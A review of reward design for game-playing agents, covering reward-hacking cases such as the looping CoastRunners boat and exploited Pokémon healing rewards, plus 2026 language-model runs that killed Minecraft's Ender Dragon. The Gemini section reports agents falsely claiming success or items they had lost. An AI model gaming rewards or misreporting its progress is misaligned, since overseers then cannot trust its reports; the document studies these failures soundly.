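Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) point out in *CODE-SHARP* that both ELLM and OMNI need people to write the software that translates between the game and the language model. Their method instead gives the model the game's source code. The model writes small reward programs, each with a test for success and a list of requirements. The program for a stone pickaxe, for instance, requires stone. If the agent has none, the program passes control to the one for mining stone, which may pass control to the one for a wooden pickaxe. The agent earns a reward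 for each program it completes, so it follows a chain of milestones written by the model rather than by a person.

A new program joins the collection only if the agent's success at it rises by at least five percentage points in a trial. This directly tests reachability in Cornelisse's sense. Starting from a random policy, the agent reached a median success rate across the game's achievements six times that of ELLM and OMNI after 100 million steps in Craftax-Classic. However, the source code reveals a lot, because it has to contain every recipe in the game.

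*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a chosen goal and the game's manual. A language model proposes skills and specifies what each requires, what it uses up and how to reward it. The agent learns the skills in order and keeps practising the earlier ones, earning credit if they leave it in a good position for the next. It can also restart from a saved state just before the skill it is learning. Once the agent has succeeded a few times, the language model compares those attempts with its own description of the skill and corrects mistakes, such as too low an iron requirement.

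The agents collected diamonds in 88.2% of episodes in Craftax-Classic, 1.9 times the rate of the best alternative. In full Craftax, they reached the Gnomish Mines, an early dungeon floor, in 9.1% of episodes, while the other methods never did. Cornelisse's policy later got much deeper with the game's own milestone rewards and 20 billion steps of training, so agents have not yet got further with model-written rewards than with a good list of milestones written by people.

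These chains are still shorter than the route to the dragon. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts at most eight levels of dependency in Crafter, with the diamond at the deepest, and none of the Minecraft experiments here followed the chain past a diamond. A language model could easily extend the chain to the dragon, but SCALAR corrects its description of a skill only after the agent has used that skill successfully at least once. If an agent never found a fortress, a mistake in the description of how to get a blaze rod would go uncorrected.

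## Case reports and studies of badly designed rewards

People wrote bad rewards long before language models did. Some of the evidence comes from reports on single agents that went wrong, and some comes from studies in which researchers watched experts design rewards or checked rewards from published papers.

### The boat that never finished

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people try to finish first, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score by researchers who assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the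 track, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, as happened with the bicycle agent. But OpenAI's researchers added no shaping. They used the game's own score, which works well enough for people because they already want to win the race. The agent could gain points by looping only because the targets kept reappearing and, unlike milestones, gave points every time.

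### Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from 1996, is much closer to Minecraft in length. The player catches and trains creatures called Pokémon and has to beat eight gym leaders and then a champion. *The Environment*, a page about a project to train an agent on the whole game, puts an average first playthrough at 25 hours.

GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* describes an early attempt by the programmer Peter Whidden, who gave an agent 50,000 hours of practice and repeatedly had to change its rewards. Whidden first rewarded the agent whenever the screen showed something noticeably new. The agent explored, but it also stood watching animated water, much like agents that get stuck watching a noisy television. It also ran away from battles because they earned it no reward.

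Whidden therefore added a reward for the total level of the Pokémon in the agent's party. At one point the agent stored some of its Pokémon at a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, and lost a lot of reward at once. It then avoided the centers until Whidden changed the reward again. The agent also bought a nearly useless Pokémon called Magikarp more than 10,000 times, because each purchase added five levels to the party.

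The agent beat the first gym leader, Brock, but never got through Mt. Moon, the cave on the way to the second. Whidden (username PWhiddy) later released a version in *PokemonRedExperiments* that rewards new map coordinates instead of new-looking screens. This version reaches Cerulean City, on the other side of Mt. Moon.

Whidden then joined a more systematic study. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on roughly the first fifth of the game, up to the end of Cerulean City. They combined four rewards:

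| Reward | Purpose | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 for each event, such as winning a trainer battle or advancing the story | Leading the agent through the story | Agents often skipped the second gym leader, Misty, who earned them no more than an optional event |
| 0.005 for each new map coordinate | Exploration | At ten times the size, agents explored and did little else |
| Up to 2.5 for each Pokémon healed | Keeping the team healthy | Some agents prolonged fights to keep healing |
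| 0.5 per level up to 22 levels in total, then 0.125 | Building a team strong enough for Misty | No clear benefit, since agents did about as well without it |

The healing reward caused the most trouble. Bringing one Pokémon from almost no health to full health earned nearly 2.5, while beating a gym leader earned 2. Agents that started with Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in Mt. Moon. Both Pokémon can drain health from their opponent, so the fights hardly ever ended and the agent collected a reward each time Bulbasaur recovered. These agents averaged 399 heals per episode, compared with 13 for agents that started with Squirtle.

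The researchers also removed or enlarged individual rewards. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached each goal at the best point in training. Agents started with Squirtle unless otherwise noted.

| Version | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four rewards | 99 | 85 | 27 |
| No level reward | 95 | 79 | 31 |
| No healing reward | 99 | 91 | 7 |
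| Exploration reward ten times as large | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| No exploration reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bulbasaur, all four rewards | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97 | 26 | 0 |
| Skilled human players | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each version had five training runs, and the results for Misty varied too much between runs for small differences to mean much. The exploration reward had a clear effect, however. Without it, agents hardly left the starting town. With the reward at its normal size, an agent had to visit 400 new squares to earn as much as it got for one event. With the reward ten times larger, it had to visit only 40, and agents avoided even battles and menus to save steps for walking.

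Another failure came from the discount factor. In a version where the agent picked its own first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander because Charmander was one step closer, although Squirtle does best against Brock. With γ = 0.997, waiting one more step for the event reward of 2 reduces its value by 0.006. The reward of 2 for beating Brock comes more than 3,000 steps later, so its value at the time of the choice is only about 0.0002. Even a guaranteed win against Brock would therefore not have made up for the extra step.

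None of the agents reached the third gym. A tree blocks the way, and to cut it down the agent has to obtain an item, use it to teach a Pokémon a new move, and use that move from a menu. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of this. Pleines and colleagues think the agent would need another reward for these steps, but they warn that refining the reward further could give the agent new ways to exploit it.

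The project behind *The Environment* got an agent to the end of the game by combining shaped rewards with scripts. Its software gave the agent unlimited money, threw away surplus items and solved the boulder puzzles. *Results*, another page from the project, reports winning runs with each script removed individually, but no run stable enough to prove that the agent can win without any of them. The project's success is encouraging for the dragon task because it suggests that hand-written rewards can get an agent through a very long game if programmers handle the places where it gets stuck.

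Training can easily go wrong even on short tasks. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes agents that repeated the same actions in loops, kept opening menus or wandered about. The paper's own system tries only to leave the player's house, reach the tall grass and win the first battle, and it includes several mechanisms against loops and repeated button presses. Tim Rocktäschel, who helped create the NetHack research platform, similarly says in TWIML's *Who is Tim Rocktäschel?* that rewarding an agent in NetHack for kills and for going down the dungeon made it "completely berserk".

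### How often experts get rewards wrong

Case reports show that a failure can happen, but not how often. Failures like the burning boat that goes in circles make better stories than rewards that worked, so people are more likely to write about them.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, came closer to measuring a rate. They asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, to design a reward for a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent counts as hungry unless it ate at the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

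Each expert had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four numbers, one reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise matches the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of the experts added some form of shaping. They tried 4.1 different sets of rewards on average, usually by training an agent, looking at the result and adjusting the numbers.

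The researchers checked the final rewards by computing the best policy under each one and comparing its performance with that of the best policy for the real goal. When food and water were close together, 83% of the rewards passed. Only 47% passed in every layout, so 16 of the 30 experts had written a reward that misstated the goal.

One reward function gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under it is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. As a rough calculation, suppose the food is nine steps from the water. A successful trip earns about 2.7 on the way there, 10 for ten steps of eating, and −9 for walking back hungry and thirsty. That is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while an agent that stays at the water earns about 0.3 per step. More than half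 of trips do worse than this, because the agent gets thirsty before reaching the food.

In the recorded sessions, 83% of experts judged how good each state was on its own, which made this kind of mistake possible. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

The experts also tended to choose rewards that did badly with other algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 experts who had tried several rewards and settled on one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. They retrained agents with three standard algorithms, and for 15 of the 22 experts (68%), a reward the expert had rejected clearly beat the final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case, the rejected reward kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, compared with 0.2 for the final choice under the same algorithm.

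The 68% figure is less reliable than the 53% figure for misstating the goal. The threshold for "clearly" was only four steps per episode, and the main test didn't check whether the final reward was better with the expert's own algorithm, so some experts may simply have picked a worse reward.

A larger experiment without human participants gives better evidence that a reward can suit one setup and fail in another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with Q-learning at different discount factors (γ). The rewards' rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. One reward kept the agent fed for 43 to 51 steps per episode at γ = 0.8, but for only 2 to 10 at γ = 0.99. This suggests that the corridor bonus, which worked at γ = 0.9 and failed at γ = 0.99, was not an isolated case.

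The study covers one toy problem and an hour of work per person, so 53% isn't an error rate for reward design in general. A Minecraft researcher would have months to find mistakes, but the reward would be far more complicated, and the researcher couldn't compute the best policy to check it. The participants' trial-and-error method is common, though. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used it for their most recent reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, a measure of how well a reward function's ranking of behavior agrees with a person's preferences.

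### Rewards from published driving research

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 peer-reviewed papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. In 13 of the papers, the reward clearly included shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes. They then studied ten of the 19 closely.

Their simplest test compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly everyone would choose to stay parked, but the crash had the higher return in seven of the nine papers for which the researchers could calculate both.

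Another test measures how much risk a reward accepts. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, and find the value at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

If staying parked is worth 0, a successful trip 10 and a crash −10, then p is 0.5. An agent trained on this reward should drive whenever more than half of its trips succeed. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

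The cars trained with these flawed rewards didn't necessarily behave that badly. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the behavior the papers reported. They suspect the designers noticed such behavior during development and adjusted the reward until it stopped. All eight research teams that described their design process used trial and error. This can remove a visible problem without making the reward match the goal, so the problem may return when someone trains for longer or changes the algorithm.

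Before training anything, a designer could run the same kind of comparison on a reward for killing the dragon. The uncorrected milestone reward that ranked collecting optional items above killing the dragon half the time would have failed this test.

### A competition without reward functions

For some tasks, no one knows how to write a reward function. The BASALT competition, which ran in 2021 and 2022, set four such tasks in Minecraft: finding a cave, making a waterfall, building an animal pen in a village, and building a house that matches the village. In the waterfall task, the agent started in the mountains with a bucket of water. In the 2022 version, it had five minutes to build "a beautiful waterfall" and move to a good spot for a picture of it.

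Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, give several reasons for leaving reward functions out of the competition's tasks. Training treats a reward function as the full definition of good behavior in every situation, but it is imperfect evidence of what the designer wants. Many useful tasks, such as writing a good summary, also have no precise definition. The organizers hoped to encourage methods that learn from demonstrations, comparisons and other human feedback, partly because such methods might help align powerful AI systems with people's goals.

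The researchers chose Minecraft because many simpler games reveal their goal through play. In Atari games, an agent that makes no progress often gets stuck or dies, so even an agent trained only on curiosity can score well. An agent in Minecraft can't learn from staying alive that someone wants it to make a waterfall.

People watched videos of the entries in pairs and chose the agent that had done the task better, and a rating system turned their choices into scores. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 3,049 valid judgments from 65 people in 2022. The judges called a draw in 28% of comparisons for the cave task and 44% for the animal pen task. The table shows some of the 2022 scores, which are meaningful only relative to each other.

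| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human player 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human player 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organizers' imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
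| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The winning team, GoUp, came closest to matching the human players on the waterfall task. Its agent moved around using a policy pretrained on Minecraft videos, recognized targets such as caves and animals using networks trained on hand-labeled images, and followed scripts for the parts that a person could describe precisely. UniTeam's agent searched the human recordings for the situation most like its own and copied what the player had done next.

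The 2021 winner, KAIROS, had also combined learning with scripts (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*). Its agent learned to navigate by imitation and used a network trained on about 82,000 labeled images to decide when to switch to the next subtask. Hand-written knowledge did very well here, as it did in the unrestricted diamond competition.

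The third-placed team in 2021, NotYourRL, tried to learn a reward by training a network to predict which of two video clips was better. The team didn't have time to collect human judgments, so a program labeled the pairs using simple rules, such as ranking human play above the agent's and later clips above earlier ones. The network predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time in all four tasks, but training on its reward didn't visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of the final entry. A network can distinguish human play from clumsy play without learning what the task requires, such as what makes a waterfall good. The team expected real human judgments to work better.

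### Hard to reach or hard to score

Killing the dragon and making a good waterfall are difficult for opposite reasons. A program can check whether the dragon is dead, but an untrained agent will almost never kill it. An agent on a mountainside with a bucket can make a waterfall with one well-placed action, but no program can reliably tell whether it is beautiful.

A designer who adds rewards to the dragon task can easily check some steps, such as whether the agent has a blaze rod in its inventory. It is harder to judge whether the agent is searching sensibly for a fortress or is well enough prepared to enter the End. To reward these qualities, the designer has to substitute something measurable, such as the number of arrows the agent carries, and the agent may then keep collecting arrows instead of going to the End. The targets in CoastRunners and the party levels in Pokémon were substitutes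 of this kind.

The dragon task has one safeguard that the waterfall task lacks. The designer can count dragon kills and discover that the reward isn't working, however high the agent's return is. The program that counts kills has to be correct, unlike the one that accepted a hallucinated Oracle in NetHack. Until the first kill, though, the designer has to judge each change to the reward by how promising the agent's play looks.

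## Runs by language-model agents that finished the game

The agents that killed the Ender Dragon in September and October 2026 relied on language models, which had already learned a great deal about Minecraft from human-written text. In the best-documented run, four copies of a general-purpose coding agent received one paragraph about the goal and no intermediate rewards.

### From diamond tools to a single instruction

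The approach goes back to Voyager (2023), in which the language model GPT-4 controlled a Minecraft character by writing programs. Voyager saved useful programs in a skill library, and an automatic curriculum proposed what to try next. The programs used Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library that can read a character's surroundings and give it basic commands, such as walking to a point, digging a block or attacking. Successors such as GITM, JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1 added planners, memory or learned skills designed for Minecraft. According to Faldor and colleagues, the long tasks these agents completed were mainly in the Overworld, and none of the reported results went much further than making diamond tools.

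Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept only Mineflayer. Four coding agents running the language model Gemini 4 Argon each controlled one player. The agents had the tools they would have for ordinary software work, including a code editor, web search, and a memory with a private part and a part shared by the team.

An agent acts by writing a short program, for example one that walks to certain coordinates and mines all the iron ore within 16 blocks. The program runs until it finishes or reaches a time limit. The agent then receives text giving its position, health and inventory, what it found, or an error message, and writes the next program. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. Each player had a program running about 40% of the time, and the game continued while the agent read results and thought.

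The agents' task was to defeat the dragon, starting from where the game placed them, by any means that the rules of survival mode allow. They could divide the work as they liked. Their other instructions, which were the same for every task, were to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, write down lessons, report honestly, and not exploit flaws in the environment. None of the instructions included any strategy for Minecraft.

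A fifth agent, the Observer, never played. It compared the players' claims with the server's records and watched for cheating.

### Twenty-seven hours

The team killed the dragon 27 hours and 14 minutes after running its first program. By then it had run 2,783 programs, and its players had died 605 times. The table shows when a player first reached each step, beginning with stone tools.

| Step | Time into the run | Time since the previous step |
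| --- | --- | --- |
| Stone tools | 0 h 06 min | |
| Iron tools and bucket | 0 h 14 min | 8 min |
| Flint and steel | 1 h 04 min | 50 min |
| Nether portal | 1 h 42 min | 38 min |
| Nether fortress | 2 h 57 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Ender pearls | 3 h 06 min | 9 min |
| Blaze rods | 4 h 17 min | 1 h 11 min |
| Eyes of Ender | 10 h 43 min | 6 h 26 min |
| Stronghold portal | 13 h 17 min | 2 h 34 min |
| The End | 13 h 33 min | 16 min |
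| All ten crystals destroyed | 26 h 34 min | 13 h 01 min |
| Ender Dragon | 27 h 14 min | 40 min |

The gaps before the Eyes of Ender and before the last crystal account for 71% of the run. The agents went from nothing to iron tools in 14 minutes, far more than agents trained from scratch can reliably achieve in half an hour.

Ten minutes into the run, one agent proposed a division of labor in the game's chat. Another replied with a different plan within a minute, and they soon settled into roles. One agent looked for food and flint, one dug for diamonds, one smelted iron, and one prepared the portal using lava it had found in a village.

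In the Nether, three of the agents collected pearls with a trick that experienced players also use. An Enderman teleports towards a player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall and can't fit under a ceiling two blocks high. The agents built low shelters, looked out and let the Endermen come to them. They had 15 pearls in a shared chest after five and a half hours.

The blaze powder took longer because the agents kept losing it. One player burned to death while carrying twelve portions, and a fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items. The agents needed more than six hours to bring enough back to the Overworld.

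An Eye of Ender, when thrown, flies towards the nearest stronghold. One agent threw two from different places and recorded the position of each eye every 50 milliseconds. It then solved

P₁ + t₁u₁ = P₂ + t₂u₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the places it threw from, u₁ and u₂ are the directions in which the eyes flew, and t₁ and t₂ are the unknown distances. On a flat map this is two equations with two unknowns. The first throw was from (17.5, −164.5) in the direction (0.324, −0.946), and the two lines crossed at (432, −1376), about 1,280 blocks away. The portal room was 43 blocks from that point.

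The agents could calculate the stronghold's location from two observations by using the fact that a thrown eye of ender flies toward it, so no designer had to supply the location in advance.

On the way there, the player carrying all twelve eyes of ender drowned, which left the team five minutes to recover them. Two agents sent a teammate the exact location and the deadline, and it collected all twelve with two and a half minutes left.

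### Fourteen hours in the End

The team spent half the run in the End, where the dragon killed players 69 times. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state from the game, including the number of its current behavior phase, and wrote rules for fighting it, such as approaching only while it is perched and never waiting on the platform where players arrive. When the dragon got stuck, all four players jumped into the void within six minutes of each other. This sent them back to their beds in the Overworld, so the game unloaded the empty End and reset the dragon.

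About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that the crystals on the obsidian pillars kept restoring the dragon to full health. It also worked out how to destroy them without a pickaxe, by climbing a stack of dirt beside each pillar, punching the crystal and digging back down by hand. The team took four hours and forty minutes to destroy all ten crystals. The player that then landed the final blow had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

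Most guides for human players explain the crystals, so Gemini had probably encountered the advice many times in training. The team still fought in the End for more than seven hours before acting on that advice.

Up to the win, the four players made roughly 24,000 calls to Gemini, with 1.35 billion tokens (word fragments) of input. Most of that input was text the model had already processed and could reuse cheaply. This usage would have cost about $520 at the introductory public price, or $1,040 at the standard one.

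The team's 27 hours compare well with the 45-hour median for ordinary players, but four players for 27 hours is 109 player-hours.

### What took the place of a reward

The agents received no numerical reward, even for "advancements", the built-in achievements that Minecraft announces. One of these, "Free the End", appears in the server's log and is the proof that they killed the dragon. The model itself didn't change during the run, so the agents kept anything they learned in their notes and programs.

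The agents' knowledge from training replaced most of the exploration that a reward learner needs. A random policy would carry a bucket to a lava pool only by chance, while Gemini could plan to do so from the start as a step toward obsidian, a portal and blaze rods. In the thirteen-step example, this kind of head start made the wait for the first kill short. Gemini's chance of completing a step was probably high early in the run and much lower later.

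The agents also set their own intermediate goals, which resembled a milestone list. These goals had no fixed values, so an agent couldn't get more reward by collecting optional items than by killing the dragon. One player went to mine diamonds early in the run, although the route to the dragon doesn't require them. Under an uncorrected milestone reward, that detour would have added to the agent's return, but here it was useful only if the diamonds helped with the fight.

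Written feedback helped the agents identify what had gone wrong, much as credit assignment does for a reward learner. When an episode ends without a reward, a reward learner gets the same zero whatever the cause. About 22% of the team's programs ended in an error, but each error came with a message, and an agent could often fix the cause in its next program. The agents could also draw a lesson from a single loss. After the Ghast destroyed the dropped items, one agent posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later another posted the underlying cause and a fix.

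The agents shared such lessons quickly. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items. A function that works around it appears in 655 of the later programs, from all four players. Another function, which stops leftover code from a program that has run out of time, appears in 1,519. No guide to Minecraft would have covered all of these problems, so the agents did learn some things during the run.

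An agent can misjudge its own progress, much as a designer can write a reward that misstates the goal. One program falsely reported success, and the agent retracted the claim two minutes later. Another agent burned to death carrying twelve blaze powder and, one second later, reported that it was on its way back with the powder. A teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes. These errors did little harm because the agents could check claims against the state of the game, and the final goal was easy to verify.

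Dying in Minecraft also erases less progress than failing does in most training setups. The team died once every 2.7 minutes on average, or about once every 11 minutes per player. DreamerV3's episodes ended at the player's death, and under that rule these agents would almost certainly have failed long before the End. In this run a dead player lost whatever it was carrying, but the portals, bridges, chests and notes remained, so the team kept most of its completed steps. A search that restores saved states preserves progress in a similar way, but the team did so within the game's rules. The server made backups every five minutes, which were used only to recover from technical failures.

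### What the interface made easier

Mineflayer gives an agent exact data on the blocks and creatures around it, including blocks behind solid rock that a human player could find only by digging. The agents could also read the dragon's internal state, which a human player can't see, and a plugin planned their walking routes. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They say that playing from the screen with a mouse and keyboard, as SIMA 2 does on short tasks, is still much harder. No agent that plays this way appears to have killed the dragon by early December 2026.

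The researchers also chose Easy difficulty, on which monsters deal less damage and hunger can't kill a player. The setting probably matters most in the End, where the last player almost died.

A smaller uncertainty is whether the agents looked up a guide online. They had a search tool, and their instructions don't seem to have forbidden it. They probably didn't rely on a guide, since none of their game programs made a network request and no web source appears in their chat or the Observer's report. However, an agent could have searched outside its game programs.

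The biggest gap in the evidence is that the team played only once. This was the researchers' first launch, so they didn't pick the best of several runs. But a setup that wins only one time in five could also have won on its first launch. The researchers also didn't vary the setup, so it isn't clear whether the team needed four players, the shared memory or the data on hidden blocks.

### Earlier kills and the claim to be first

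Two community projects had also reported dragon kills, and Faldor and colleagues cite both.

| Project | Agent | What people supplied | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Four Gemini 4 Argon agents | The standard Mineflayer library and its route planner | Easy |
| AI Bengineering | One Claude Opus 5 agent | 37 high-level Minecraft tools | Normal |
| Malde | A planner with a second model that selects actions | A fixed world known from speedrunning | Peaceful |

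The Claude Opus 5 run killed the dragon on 15 September 2026, so the Gemini run was not the first kill by a language-model agent. The paper makes the narrower claim of the first "end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents", and adds that the agents had no world scouted in advance and used no human-written, game-specific tools except standard Mineflayer. Without those conditions, the claim would conflict with the Claude run, which the paper cites.

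The 37 tools spared Claude from writing and debugging its own code, and a high-level tool can contain a lot of its programmer's knowledge of the game. But Claude also played alone and faced stronger monsters. Since the tools made the game easier and the other conditions made it harder, the two runs don't show which model plays better.

Malde's run was also easier because it used Peaceful difficulty and a fixed world. Peaceful difficulty removes most monsters, normally including the blazes and Endermen that supply the ingredients for Eyes of Ender. In a fixed world, the locations of the portal and stronghold can be known before the game starts.

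### Agents that stopped making progress

GPT-6 Astra never killed the dragon in a 141-hour test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, although the test lasted five times as long as the Gemini run. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, an exploding monster called a Creeper destroyed the chest holding the agent's most valuable late-game items and the bed where it would have come back after dying. The agent later spent several hours doing nothing but growing potatoes.

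Vals AI stated that Astra had got further in Minecraft than any other AI system. That record was already out of date when Tom's Hardware published its article on 16 September, because Claude Opus 5 had killed the dragon the day before.

The agent chose its own goals, and after the explosion it kept choosing small ones. That is a simpler explanation for the potato farming than the very human loss of motivation the article describes. An agent without a game reward can't get stuck collecting the wrong reward, but nothing in the game pushes it back towards the dragon either. The Gemini team also stored items in chests, but its players could replace each other's losses. That may be one reason the team recovered, though comparing it with a single failed run by a different model can't establish this.

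A vague goal seems to make this kind of drift more likely. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol, also acting through Mineflayer, spent three hours in a survival world with the instruction to "build a thriving civilization". Twenty-two of the run's 34 deaths happened on the first night. After that, the agents mostly stayed in lit shelters, rationed food and recorded who had eaten. The agent that had become their leader told the others to stop optional building and distant scouting.

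When these agents died, they lost only the items they were carrying, as in the Gemini run. Yet they became cautious after 34 deaths among 50 players, while the Gemini team kept going through 605 deaths among four. Hiding in a shelter is plainly a failure when the goal is to kill a dragon, but an agent can reasonably see it as part of keeping a civilization alive. Y Combinator also used a different model, far more agents and a much shorter run, so the goal may not fully explain the difference.

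### The NetHack win

GPT-6 Astra did much better in NetHack, where death ends the game for good. Kenny, the programmer who set up the run, reports that the model won on 21 September 2026 after 37,140 game turns. It played a dwarven Valkyrie on Hardfought, a public server. It came fairly close on its first attempt and won on its third.

Astra wrote its own harness (the software that connects a language model to a game), and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. Kenny had built a harness in January 2026 and watched several models struggle with it. At the time, Kenny believed that a win would require a person to craft the harness carefully. Astra's harness gives the model the text screen with some added structure and lets it send several key presses at once. Small programs handle tedious tasks, and the model keeps its notes in files instead of one very long conversation.

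Astra also had access to NetHack's source code, which Kenny calls playing "open book". The source, which human players also read, contains the exact rules for every monster and item, including many that a player could otherwise learn only by dying. The model therefore had little need to discover the rules through play, but it still had to apply them for tens of thousands of turns. Kenny regards this as the hard part of NetHack for a language model, since a model can explain how to handle a monster and then fail to do it.

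Ryan and colleagues describe the wins by AI agents and hand-written bots, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. The criticism about characters is fair, since the Valkyrie is one of the easiest to win with. The critics' company, Antithesis, was presenting its own search system, which wins in far more dungeons but can go back and retry any moment. Astra won once in three attempts, and three attempts are too few to show how much luck it needed.

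Joseph Suarez, who develops software for training game-playing agents by reinforcement learning, considers killing the dragon far less impressive than beating NetHack. The different consequences of death in the two games are a good reason to agree. The Gemini team could make the same mistake dozens of times and keep most of its progress, while Astra had to finish a whole game of NetHack without one fatal mistake. NetHack also has many more ways to die suddenly.

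Minecraft is harder in some other respects. NetHack waits for the player's next key press, so a model can think as long as it likes, whereas Minecraft's monsters keep attacking while the agent reads an error message. Minecraft's world is also three-dimensional, and the Gemini team had to keep to one plan for more than a day. But Mineflayer handled most of the seeing and moving, and the team could keep going after losses. The NetHack win is probably better evidence of careful play, while the Gemini run is better evidence of persistence.

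### Solved or sidestepped

One way to read these results is that an agent doesn't need to learn from a game's reward. Baker and colleagues' agent needed a huge collection of videos and 25 years of play, and still made a diamond pickaxe only occasionally. The Gemini team got much further for about $520 and without any practice. For someone who only wants to kill the dragon and has a tool like Mineflayer, designing a reward now looks like wasted effort. The same is probably true of other long tasks that people have documented well and that a program can control.

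The other reading is that the runs avoided the problem instead of solving it. A sparse reward is difficult because an agent has to find it without knowing where it is, but millions of players had already found this one before the runs began and had written guides to reaching it. The $520 covers only the use of that knowledge, not Google's spending on training Gemini or the years of play behind the guides.

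These readings answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The first is about whether agents can complete a long task with almost no reward, and the runs show that they can. The second is about whether an agent can discover a long chain of steps that nobody has described to it, and the Gemini run offers only scattered evidence on that. The agents worked out the quirks of their software and how a stuck dragon behaves, but these were small discoveries within a plan they already had. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the run doesn't test whether the agent can play a game it has never seen. Games with unfamiliar rules test this better, and GPT-6 Astra does well on some of those too, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

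AI companies commonly use reinforcement learning to train coding agents, rewarding them for solving programming tasks whose results a computer can check. The first reading is therefore also too strong if it means that these agents succeeded without reinforcement learning. This training may have contributed a lot to Gemini's ability to read an error, revise a program and keep going for a day. If so, rewards helped kill the dragon, but designers gave them for short software tasks rather than for playing Minecraft.

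Runs like these could also make the original sparse reward usable, because a language-model agent that sometimes kills the dragon would sometimes receive the reward. Training would still be expensive, since a thousand attempts at the price of the Gemini run would cost about half a million dollars. With a reward only for the kill, the learner would also have to work out which of several thousand programs had contributed to it.

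## Tests on games and rules the agent has not seen

An agent that combines an Ender pearl with blaze powder may have worked out the recipe for an Eye of Ender or remembered it. The Gemini team already knew the route to the dragon, so its win doesn't show whether it could have discovered one. Researchers have tried to separate discovery from recall by changing Minecraft's rules or using games that nobody has written about.

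### Minecraft with altered recipes

Yu and Lu (*ADAM*, 2024) changed some of Minecraft's crafting recipes, so that what a language model had read about them was wrong. Their agent, ADAM, chooses among 41 ready-made actions, such as gathering wood. They replaced the action names with letters, so the agent has to find out what each action does, though it can still read item names. They compared ADAM with Voyager, the earlier agent that writes its own programs. Both used GPT-4 Turbo and had three attempts of up to 200 actions each. The table shows how many attempts succeeded and the average number of actions the successful ones took.

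| Goal | Voyager, normal recipes | Voyager, altered recipes | ADAM, normal recipes | ADAM, altered recipes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wooden tool | 3 of 3 (8) | 2 of 3 (95) | 3 of 3 (23) | 3 of 3 (28) |
| Stone tool | 3 of 3 (10) | 2 of 3 (152) | 3 of 3 (33) | 3 of 3 (52) |
| Iron tool | 3 of 3 (27) | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 (53) | 3 of 3 (94) |
| Diamond | 2 of 3 (113) | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 (68) | 2 of 3 (109) |

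Prior knowledge made Voyager much faster than ADAM at simple tools, and wrong knowledge made it much slower.

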